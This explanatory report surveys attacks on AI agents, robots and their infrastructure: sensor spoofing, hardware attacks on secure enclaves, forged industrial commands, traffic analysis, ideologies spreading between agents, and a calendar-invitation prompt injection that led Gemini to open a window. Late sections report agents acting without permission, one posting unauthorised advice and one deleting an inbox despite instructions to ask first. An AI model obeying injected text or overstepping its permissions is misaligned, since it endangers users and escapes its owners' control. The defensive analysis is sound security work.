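Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into a robot's movements. *Phantom Menace* (2025), a study of physical attacks on these models' sensors, simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, then confirmed them on real robots. The damage depended heavily on the task and the model's design. Training on simulated attacks made the models more robust.

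A test on single images would miss part of the danger, because a robot's movement changes what its camera sees next. Suppose a robot arm is $e_t$ millimetres from where it should be after step $t$, and that the false reading adds $b$ millimetres at every step. A simple model of the next error is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b$$

where $a$ is the fraction of the old error that survives the next movement. If the arm starts in the right place and $b$ is 1 millimetre, the error after 20 steps depends almost entirely on $a$:

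| Value of $a$ | What the robot does with its earlier error | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Corrects half of it | 2 mm |
| 1.0 | Leaves it as it is | 20 mm |
| 1.2 | Makes it worse by a fifth | 187 mm |

Errors can compound in this way when the camera is on the arm. As the arm drifts, the object moves towards the edge of the picture, the model estimates the object's position less accurately, and the next movement is worse. The arm may end up in a position that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess robustness over whole sequences of movement. They also point out that safety checks on a robot must run very quickly. If an arm moves ten times a second, a check that takes half a second finishes five movements late.

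An accurate second measurement, such as a fixed camera showing the arm's actual position, can bring $a$ below 1. Without such a measurement, even a stable system, where the error does not grow, can stay wrong indefinitely. If the chlorine sensor at the waterworks reads 0.3 milligrams per litre too high, the PLC will hold the displayed value at the 0.8 that the operator approved while the water contains only 0.5, and nothing in the loop will correct the error.

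### Motors, controllers and power

An attacker who can reach a motor or its controller can cause harm without deceiving anyone. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious commands to actuators and compromised safety routines among the ways an attack on agents can cause physical harm.

The most direct attack is to send the motor a command from a local control panel, a maintenance port or the wire that leads to it. Safeguards against prompt injection examine text, plans and tool calls, so they do not check this command, and the agent's log may show only correct decisions. If the attacker also controls the readings that the controller sends back, the agent has no evidence that anything is wrong.

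Stopping a machine can be as harmful as moving it. A vehicle stopped on a level crossing is in danger, and so is a patient held in mid-air by a lifting robot. At the waterworks, stopping the dosing pump leaves the water untreated. An attacker could cause this through the safety equipment, by making the separate chlorine analyser read high so that it stops the pump. The low-chlorine alarm should therefore use another sensor and sound where someone will respond.

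Cutting the power can disable the motor, the agent and the log at once, so designers decide in advance what the machinery will do without power. Brakes that electricity holds open can clamp a robot's joints when the power fails, and a spring can close a valve. Whether a valve should fail open or closed depends on the process, and software can't change that choice once the power is gone. A small battery keeps the alarm and event recorder running so that the cause of the outage can still be recorded.

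### Confidential computing and a few minutes at the server

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a rented computer without trusting the company that runs it. The processor encrypts the customer's part of memory and keeps the operator's software out of it. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which chip is running and what software it loaded. The customer checks the signature before sending secrets. A waterworks that rents a model could use this to protect its prompts from the supplier's staff.

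*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves what code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. Even when the hardware works perfectly, an agent that obeys an injected instruction still passes attestation.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a hardware attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch the encrypted traffic. Earlier estimates put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

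The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. The processor computes

$$C = E_K(A, M)$$

where $M$ is the data, $A$ is its address in memory, $K$ is a secret key and $C$ is the encrypted result. The same data at the same address always gives the same $C$. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still tell when a value recurs, and can build up a dictionary of encrypted values whose meaning is known. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the result with every write. Intel gave that up on servers in order to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

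With this method the researchers extracted the attestation signing key from a fully updated Intel server, so they could sign a statement that any machine was protected. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran a language model's chat program without protection while still passing the customer's checks. The customer would have seen valid proof and sent confidential prompts to an unprotected machine.

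The attacker must also control the server's operating system, because the board can watch only one memory channel and the system has to place the data the attacker wants there. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack, which presumably excludes the time needed to build the board and take over the operating system. A dishonest operator or technician can easily meet both conditions, but a burglar would probably need inside help.

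Researchers at KU Leuven used even cheaper equipment, a module that cost less than 50 euros, to extract data from protected servers. Their attack, Battering RAM, redirects memory addresses, whereas TEE.fail only observes memory traffic.

The manufacturers do not plan to repair the flaw. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no mitigation, saying that it does not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both positions are consistent with the companies' documentation, but some customers bought the technology because they did not want to trust whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

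A customer can check whether a machine's processor belongs to a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that a data centre sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors. The customer compares that number with the one in the attestation, a check that adds about five milliseconds. A tampered server in an attacker's home would fail it. The proposal excludes attackers who can reach the data centre's own machines, so it doesn't protect against a malicious technician there.

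*CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's protected GPUs control access to the model's weights in the card's memory but do not encrypt them there. A board in a memory slot cannot reach this memory because it is in the same package as the processor, but anyone who found another way past the access control could read the weights.

### Possession and the supply chain

An attacker who takes a device home can work on it for weeks, with no guard or camera nearby. The obvious defence is to encrypt its storage and require a PIN, but a short PIN is safe only if the device reliably counts and limits wrong guesses. An attacker who can restore an old copy of the count can keep guessing. At one guess a second, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes less than three hours.

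Modern laptops guard against this with a memory chip whose counter can only go up. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an attack on the PINs of Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, that defeats this protection with a circuit board placed between the chip and the rest of the laptop. The researchers found weaknesses both in some of the chips and in the way Intel and AMD use them. On AMD systems, the attack works even if the memory chip is sound. A long random passphrase would still protect the data, because it is too hard to guess even with no limit on attempts.

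An attacker in the supply chain has access to the hardware before its owner does. A reseller could change the software on a robot's controller, or copy a server's attestation key before selling the server. Sakurai recommends that buyers reset these keys when they install a machine. A reset cannot reveal changes to the silicon, which few buyers could detect by any means.

Buyers therefore have to trust the manufacturer on many points. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists several, including that the chip has no backdoors, that AMD stores its root keys safely and that the firmware on the chip's security processor is sound. The firmware has already failed on one generation of server chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that obtained the secret behind each chip's attestation key. Someone who controls such a server over a network could carry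 out the attack without entering the building, so a certificate of the server's location would not rule it out.

### Which defences survive

Nobody can stop a thief from making a stolen machine misbehave. Defenders can realistically aim to protect the secrets stored on it and prevent it from endangering anything else. Defences differ widely once the attacker holds the machine.

| Defence | What it is good for | If the attacker holds the device |
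|---|---|---|
| Secure boot, which checks software signatures at start-up | Keeping out altered software | Usually holds, but flaws in the chip or brief voltage faults can defeat it |
| Tamper detection | Revealing that someone opened the case | Can erase the keys if it still has power |
| Encrypted storage | Protecting data on a stolen disk | Holds if the key is not on the device |
| Shielding | Keeping out sound, light and radio | Fails, because the attacker can remove it |
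| Independent sensors | Exposing a single false reading | Hold if the second sensor is elsewhere |
| Hardwired limits | Blocking dangerous commands from any source | Fail once someone rebuilds the machine |

Encrypted storage is awkward for autonomous agents that must restart with nobody present to type a passphrase. An unstaffed pumping station, for example, has to restart by itself after a power cut, so its key must be stored on the device or come over the network. A key from the network is safer because the owner can stop supplying it after a theft, but the station then cannot restart while its connection is down.

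Each device should also have its own keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single machine on Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all shared one master key, and obtained the key to the whole network's confidential data. Similarly, if every pumping station shared a password, someone who stole one controller could gain access to all of them.

Tamper detection helps only if someone acts on it, so a switch that sends an immediate alarm limits damage much more than a seal that an inspector finds broken six months later. Secure boot checks only the software that loads at startup, so it does not detect false sensor readings or malicious instructions that the agent reads later.

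Independent sensors are most useful when they work on different principles. A false echo might cause the same error in two identical ultrasonic level sensors in one tank, but sound would hardly affect a pressure gauge at the bottom, which measures depth by the weight of the water. Equipment outside the agent has to compare the two kinds of reading and raise an alarm when they disagree, because a hijacked agent could ignore the difference.

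Hardwired limits work no matter how the attacker got in, as long as the machine is intact. A dosing pump too small to overdose the water can do little harm even under a malicious command. A relief valve opens at a set pressure without computer control. An attacker has to defeat such devices by hand, one site at a time, which takes tools and knowledge of the plant and usually leaves traces.

Their weakness is that they are rigid. A small pump may not be able to deliver the extra chlorine that a real contamination requires, and it cannot prevent underdosing. To guard against underdosing, the waterworks needs its low-chlorine alarm, which must be independent of both the PLC and the agent, and an operator who can shut off the supply by hand.

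## Communication channels: links to tools, other agents and machines

Messages can be lost or forged on every link between an agent and its tools, its model, other agents or machines. For example, an operator may not learn that chlorine is low if the alarm signal never arrives, and may wrongly believe the level is safe if someone on the network sends a false all-clear.

The message that carries an accepted dose from the operator's screen to the PLC has to come from the real screen, contain the dose the operator accepted, be new, and arrive in time. Some messages, such as one containing a password, must also stay secret. A different kind of attack breaks each of these requirements.

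| What the message needs | Attack | Example at the waterworks | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sender | Impersonation | A laptop poses as the operator's screen | A secret key that proves identity |
| Unaltered content | Alteration | Someone changes 0.8 to 0.3 on the way | An authentication code or signature |
| Freshness | Replay | Someone records an order for a low winter dose and sends it again in July | A counter or time stamp |
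| Secrecy, where required | Eavesdropping | Someone copies the key to the model supplier's service | Encryption |
| Timely arrival | Jamming, or flooding with traffic | Radio noise drowns out a remote tank's readings | A second route, and a safe response to silence |

A single authentication code can stop impersonation, alteration and replay. The screen and the PLC share a secret key $K$. For each message $m$, the screen computes a short tag

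$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n, m)$$

where $n$ is a counter that rises with every message. The PLC repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if it gets the same $t$ and $n$ is higher than any it has accepted before. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a different dose, and a recorded message has an old $n$. A digital signature works similarly, but only the sender holds the signing key, so other people can check a message without being able to forge one.

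Encryption alone does not guarantee that a message is unaltered. With some ciphers, an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip a bit of the decrypted text by flipping the same bit of the encrypted text. TLS, the standard behind secure websites, therefore combines encryption with authentication. Cryptography cannot ensure that a message arrives, so jamming requires other defenses.

### Links to tools, agents and models

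An agent that reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can connect to the wrong server. In their survey of agent networks, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who registers a server as "mcp-github" to catch agents looking for "github-mcp". TLS doesn't stop this attack, because it protects the connection to whichever server the agent chooses. The owner can prevent it by giving the agent a fixed list of servers and their keys.

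Even the right server can send harmful data if an attacker has taken it over. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) points out that an agent implicitly trusts what an MCP server returns.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes a card, which is a file at a web address that describes what the agent can do. Agents prove their identity with the same kinds of login token that websites use. Piccardo and colleagues object that A2A checks who is making a request but not why. A hijacked agent with valid credentials could therefore turn another agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own privileges.

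A2A requests may also pass through several agents, any of which can add or remove text. TLS protects each connection between agents, but not the message while an intermediate agent is handling it. If the original sender signs the request, the last agent can detect changes. Signing works for a payment order that must arrive unchanged, but not for a document that an intermediate agent is supposed to summarise.

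One attacker can also pose as many agents. Wang and colleagues describe a Sybil attack in which thousands of fake agents with forged cards outvote the real ones in a group decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, refusing any agent or key that is not in it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

The link to a cloud model carries the agent's whole context to the model and the model's output back. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could substitute a different model at the supplier's end. TLS proves which company's server is answering, but not which model it is running. The waterworks can at least treat the model as untrustworthy and check each answer, and the PLC keeps working if the internet connection fails.

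### Links inside a robot

Many robots use ROS 2, a set of open-source programs and standards for connecting a robot's components. A camera program publishes its images under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. Movement commands can travel the same way. ROS 2 usually sends these messages over DDS, a transport standard that lets programs on a network discover each other automatically.

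This makes it easy to add a new sensor, but with the default settings, any program that can join the network may also be able to publish false readings or movement commands. ROS 2 has optional security features that give each program a certificate and restrict which topics it can use. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even with these features on, stored keys, configuration and the way owners install the system can remain weak points.

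A forged ROS 2 message can do more damage when a robot uses a language model. In a conventional robot, the message might affect one component, but if the software converts it to text for a model, the model may use it as evidence when planning the whole task.

### Industrial commands without proof of a sender

Modbus, a protocol that many controllers still use, dates from 1979, when plant control networks usually had no outside connections. In the original protocol, a command includes the address of the receiving device but no proof of who sent it, so a controller will typically obey any correctly formatted command it receives. If the waterworks uses such a controller, the approval screen would not protect against someone who can send commands on the network behind it.

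In its February 2026 guidance *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, CISA warned that attackers can impersonate a device or change a message on its way to one. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades, but few plants have adopted them.

CISA interviewed the people who own and run industrial equipment to find out why secure protocols have been slow to catch on, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of losing availability among the main obstacles. That fear is reasonable because secure protocols need keys or certificates, and a controller may reject genuine commands if a certificate expires. Both ends of a link also have to support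 the new protocol, so one old controller can delay the change for a whole production line for years.

A cheaper option is to keep the old protocol and put a gateway at each end of a vulnerable stretch of network to authenticate the traffic between them. As Help Net Security points out, this does not protect communications outside that stretch, so a laptop plugged in next to the PLC could still send it commands.

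Plants can often begin with authentication and leave the traffic unencrypted. The chlorine dose hardly needs to be kept secret, and engineers can still read unencrypted messages when diagnosing a fault. The best time to require authentication is when buying new equipment, because products without built-in security are difficult and costly for their owners to defend, as CISA's *Secure by Demand* warns.

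### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of a message but usually not its length. In common forms of TLS,

$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Many services stream a model's answer, which means that they send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. An observer on the network therefore sees a series of packet sizes and intervals that depends on the text.

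In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted replies reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing data, then tested them on versions of the question the classifiers had not seen.

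The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, a spy could find a fifth of the target conversations for those 17 models with no false alarms.

That projection needs caution, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a spy monitoring 10,000 ordinary conversations and one target would expect 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct ones, so only about 7% of the alarms would be right. The experiment shows convincingly that the topic leaks, but not that mass surveillance would be as accurate as projected.

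McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, a model for which the fixes worked unusually badly.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth streaming |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding.

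An agent usually has an easier fix, because nobody is reading its answer as it is generated. The waterworks harness can request the whole answer at once and wait a few seconds longer. An observer would then see only the answer's total length and the time it took.

Even when traffic is encrypted, the order and timing of an agent's calls to the model can reveal what kind of task it is working on. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic from teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

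When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about message size, the classifier still identified the task with 54% to 59% accuracy, so padding alone would not hide it. But the attacker knew the ten possible tasks in advance, and all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier had trained on teams organised differently, so tasks would probably be harder to identify on real networks.

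An organisation can use the same signals to find agents that staff have installed without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the method needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent, and that it cannot identify which employee is responsible. The paper also notes that inferring topics comes close to reading private content.

### A message that spreads between agents

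A hijacked agent can send other agents the kind of text that hijacked it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with six agents that shared a coding project. They gave one agent instructions to promote an ideology and allowed it only to send private messages. The ideologies ranged from harmless devotion to whales to AI supremacy over humans. An automated search had found wording that spread well.

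Each agent had 30 turns and could keep notes in a memory file. An agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. When the infected agent could message all the others, AI supremacy spread among agents that used DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those that used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless ideologies spread more widely.

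Far fewer agents adopted an ideology when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the message on to the rest. In a separate experiment, agents talked briefly in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. Some messages survived ten such steps, but they often became milder.

A simple calculation shows when an outbreak grows. If each infected agent contacts $k$ new agents and infects each with probability $p$, it infects

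$$R = kp$$

others on average. The outbreak tends to grow if $R$ is above 1 and to die out if it is below. With $p$ at 20%, an agent that contacts four others infects 0.8 on average, while one that contacts ten infects two. If that continued, the fifth round would bring 32 new infections.

An owner can therefore lower $k$ by restricting which agents may message each other, or lower $p$ by adding a brief warning about such messages to each agent's system prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the warning gave almost complete immunity. It takes very little effort to add, but an attacker who knows about it may find wording that works despite it, so it is best to restrict messages as well.

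Default settings can make it much easier for an attack to spread between agents. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and spread over as many as five steps. When it spread through a malicious skill, the success rate was 82%. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

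### Signed messages can be false

Encryption and signatures would not have stopped either outbreak, because the messages came from genuine members of the group. A hijacked agent that holds a signing key will sign false reports, and so will an honest agent whose sensor is wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that the other agents cannot distinguish honest errors from deliberate manipulation.

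Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that, before relying on another robot's claim, a robot check who made the claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Other agents can supply such evidence, but only if the group can cope with a member that tells different agents different things.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out how many members this takes. One member sends a value to all the others. The honest receivers must all end up using the same value, and if the sender is honest, it must be the value that it sent. When messages are unsigned and up to $f$ members may lie, a group of $n$ members can guarantee this only if

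$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one liar. Suppose agents A, B, C and D monitor the same reservoir, and A reports its chlorine level to the others. B, C and D then tell each other what A told them. Each of them has three values, one directly from A and two through the others, and uses the median.

| Liar | What A sends to B, C and D | What they tell each other | What the honest receivers have | Value they use |
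|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | B and C pass on 0.8, D claims 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | All pass on what they received | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 |

If D sends false values, B and C outvote it. If A does, the procedure guarantees that the other three agree, here on 0.5, but not that 0.5 is the true level.

With only A, B and C, the method fails. Suppose B receives 0.8 from A, and C claims that A sent 0.3. Either C is lying or A sent them different values, and B receives the same messages in both cases. Since A may be honest, B has to use 0.8. But if A is the liar, C received 0.3 from A and has to use it for the same reason, so the two honest agents disagree.

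Protecting against more liars quickly increases the number of agents and messages needed. The procedure takes nine messages with four agents, one of which may lie. If two may lie, it requires seven agents and, with Lamport and colleagues' general method, 156 messages.

The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it and notices if one is missing, that honest members follow the procedure exactly, and that no more than $f$ members lie. The basic version also assumes that every member can contact every other directly. Jamming stops messages from arriving, impersonation misleads receivers about the sender, and a Sybil attack can push the number of liars above $f$, so even an "unsigned" system needs secure links.

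Unforgeable signatures make the task easier. If A signs 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, B and C can show each other the signed messages and prove that A lied. Three agents are then enough to handle one liar, and Lamport and colleagues show that a group can reach agreement with any number of liars. But if A signs the same false value for everyone, B and C can't detect the lie by comparing signatures.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that their outputs vary, others cannot verify their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents based on small Qwen3 models tried to agree on a number. A single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse, and larger groups did worse even when every agent was honest.

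Conventional code can remove much of this difficulty by exchanging the values and picking the middle one, while each model supplies only its own estimate. The code follows the procedure exactly, and no agent can talk another into changing the rule. It is harder to guarantee that the number of lying agents stays within the limit.

### Why copies of one model may fail together

Four agents offer little protection against one liar if the same message can turn all four into liars. Suppose a hostile document fools each agent with a probability of 5%. If the agents fail independently, the chance that it fools two or more of the four, which is more than the procedure can handle, is

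$$1 - 0.95^4 - 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^3 \approx 1.4\%$$

If the four agents are copies that always fail together, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single agent, so the other three add cost without reducing that chance.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their outputs vary and they may have different instructions. But in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the model the agents used strongly affected whether AI supremacy spread. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that checks another model's plans, since the two may have the same weaknesses if they share a model, prompt style or source of information.

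The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends having redundant agents check each other and requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, it recommends that a person approve as well. Checks by agents are more useful if the agents use models from different developers. Two models that read the same false data sheet may still make the same mistake, so at least one needs another source.

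### Choosing protection for a link

Owners can combine several protections, since each leaves a different gap.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual authentication | Strangers posing as either end | False messages from a hijacked member | Someone has to issue, renew and withdraw keys |
| Broker | Messages that break the rules on who may send what | False content in permitted messages | If it fails, every link through it fails |
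| One-way link | All network traffic in the blocked direction | False or hostile data in the open direction | No replies and no remote repair |
| Safe behaviour when a link is lost | Harm from silence | Deliberate interruptions | Reduced service |

In mutual authentication, both ends of a connection prove their identity. When a computer connects to an ordinary website, usually only the website has to do so. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services. It is a sensible minimum wherever the equipment supports it. It also lets an owner who discovers a hijacked agent shut it out by revoking its certificate.

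A broker is a program that receives every message and either forwards or blocks it. It can reject a request for a dose outside the permitted range, limit how many messages an agent sends, and keep a log that the agents cannot edit. Connecting ten agents through a broker instead of directly to each other also reduces the number of links to protect from 45 to ten. However, an attacker who controls the broker can drop or change any message, so important messages should also have the original sender's signature.

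A one-way link, or data diode, physically prevents data from travelling in one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. The waterworks could use one to send tank levels from the plant to the agent's host computer. Someone who hijacked the host could not send anything back through that link. The operator would read the agent's proposals on an office screen and type accepted doses into the plant's own screen, which adds little work at about three changes a day.

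When a one-way link carries data out of a plant, the receiver cannot ask for a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat its data and the receiver has to watch the message counter for gaps. Ordinary TLS will not work across the link because it begins with a two-way exchange, but the sender can still sign each message. A one-way link into the plant is much less protective, because hostile instructions can travel along it even though no answer can come back. The owner also has to make sure that nobody has added a second connection that bypasses the link, such as a modem for remote maintenance.

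Any link can fail, so the equipment at each end needs a rule for what to do when messages stop arriving. Each end can regularly send a message showing that it is still working, with an authentication code and a counter so that an attacker cannot replay an old one. If several of these messages are missing, the receiver switches to a response that its designers chose in advance. In "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Lamport and colleagues, the generals retreat when no order arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

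Stopping is not always safe, though. If the waterworks loses contact with its agent, the PLC should keep the last accepted dose and alert the operator. After a few hours the tank levels may have changed a lot, so the operator has to set the dose by hand. An attacker can trigger this response at will by jamming the link. The waterworks should therefore choose a fallback it can safely maintain for as long as a repair might take, and practise running without the agent.

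## How the attack surface differs between offices, homes and public places

Losing contact with an agent for a minute is a nuisance in an office and can be an emergency on a road. As Chen and colleagues point out, the same model can behave well in one environment and fail in another. The difference comes from the tools, accounts and surroundings that an owner connects to the model at deployment. Five questions show what those connections expose:

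1. Who can send the agent content?
2. Who can touch it, or get close enough to reach it by radio?
3. What can it change?
4. How fast does harm follow?
5. Can anyone undo the harm?

Who can get within radio range of a robot matters as well as who can touch it, because many attacks need no physical contact. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of its 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The database may understate the risk from physical access, though, because it counts published flaws and researchers can test a radio link without taking a machine apart.

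Speed matters relative to the time a person needs to notice a problem and stop it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists altered files, unauthorised payments and robot movements as irreversible results of a model's errors. These results differ in how reversible they are, since a bank may recover a payment but nobody can reverse an injury. Judging whether harm can be undone also requires considering an action's consequences, because a resident can close a window in seconds but cannot undo a burglary that happened while it was open.

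| | Company's cloud agent | Agent on a personal computer | Home agent | Vehicle, drone or robot in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it content? | Customers, suppliers and connected services | Authors of web pages, files and software the owner uses | Anyone who can email or invite a resident | Anyone along its route |
| Who can touch it? | The data centre's staff | The owner, people nearby, a thief | Residents and guests; neighbours by radio | Any passer-by |
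| What can it change? | Records, messages, payments | Almost anything its owner can | Heating, windows, cameras, appliances | Its own movement, and so the safety of people nearby |
| How fast does harm follow? | Minutes to days | Seconds to hours | Seconds to hours | Less than a second to minutes |
| Can anyone undo it? | Changed records, usually; leaked data, no | Files with a backup, yes; stolen passwords need replacing | Settings, yes; recordings and burglaries, no | A wrong turn, often; an injury, no |
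| Likely first entry point | A key held by a connected service | Installed software | A shared message, or the manufacturer's cloud service | The wireless set-up or the manufacturer's cloud service |
| First defence to buy | Narrow keys that expire soon | A separate account or computer for the agent | Confirmation, outside the model, for windows, doors and cameras | Collision avoidance and a speed limit that the agent cannot override |

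The last two rows are judgements based on the cases that follow, not on incident counts.

### A company's cloud agent

Few attackers can enter the data centre where a cloud agent runs, so the agent is mainly exposed to the people who write to it and the services connected to it. Drift, which CyberScoop describes as a third-party AI chat agent for sales, had tokens that gave it access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores business records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

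The attack worked on companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. The attacker used valid tokens rather than a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and so had no need to deceive a model. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce and Salesloft, the company behind Drift, revoked the tokens on 20 August.

The same attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email feature and read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens opened only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. Because that limit held after the theft, it is good evidence for restricting what each token can access. Short-lived tokens also help, unless the thief has the refresh token that renews them. Salesloft had to revoke both the access tokens and the refresh tokens.

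An intruder may need much less than ten days. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents from the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral says they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but says Cathedral overstated the risk. A company that reviews its connected services once a quarter would not have noticed either intrusion until long after the data was taken.

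An agent can also cause trouble through employees who trust its advice. According to The News International's *Meta AI breach*, a Meta employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When someone followed this advice, engineers gained access to restricted systems for two hours. Meta said nobody mishandled user data. This was an accident, but an attacker might have produced the same advice by planting a false document for the agent to read.

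### An agent on a personal computer

An agent on a personal computer often runs with its owner's permissions, alongside software from many strangers. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-copying malware spread through packages that programmers install. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages. The malware exploited the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. An assistant reads these files whenever it works, so malicious code may run again long after installation.

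The victim only had to install an infected version. OpenAI confirmed that the first wave had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials, so the company replaced certificates. The affected packages together had over 518 million downloads, but many were probably clean versions, so the total is a poor measure of how many computers the malware reached.

Some owners exposed their agents to the whole internet, so anyone online could send the agents content, instead of only a few correspondents. Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 exposed copies of OpenClaw were leaking keys and credentials within a week of its launch.

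A personal agent can be hard to stop remotely. The News International also describes how an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite instructions to ask first. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini running it. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent would have been just as hard to stop.

A separate account or computer with only the files and keys the agent needs would limit what malware can steal through it. This would not have protected Yue's inbox, because the agent had access to the mailbox itself. The remedy there is to let the agent read and sort messages but not delete them.

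### An invitation that opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared files. They used only their own accounts and appliances. In these assistants, a central model plans each task and hands the steps to smaller agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Google had prevented the smaller agents from starting one another.

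The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the title to the central model, which was allowed to start any agent. When the user then thanked the assistant, the central model sent the home agent a command to open a window. Other invitations turned on a boiler or the lights.

The attacker had to know the victim's email address, the calendar had to accept the invitation, and the user had to have connected the appliances. Users can reject invitations from unknown senders, but Nassi and colleagues point out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already be a known sender.

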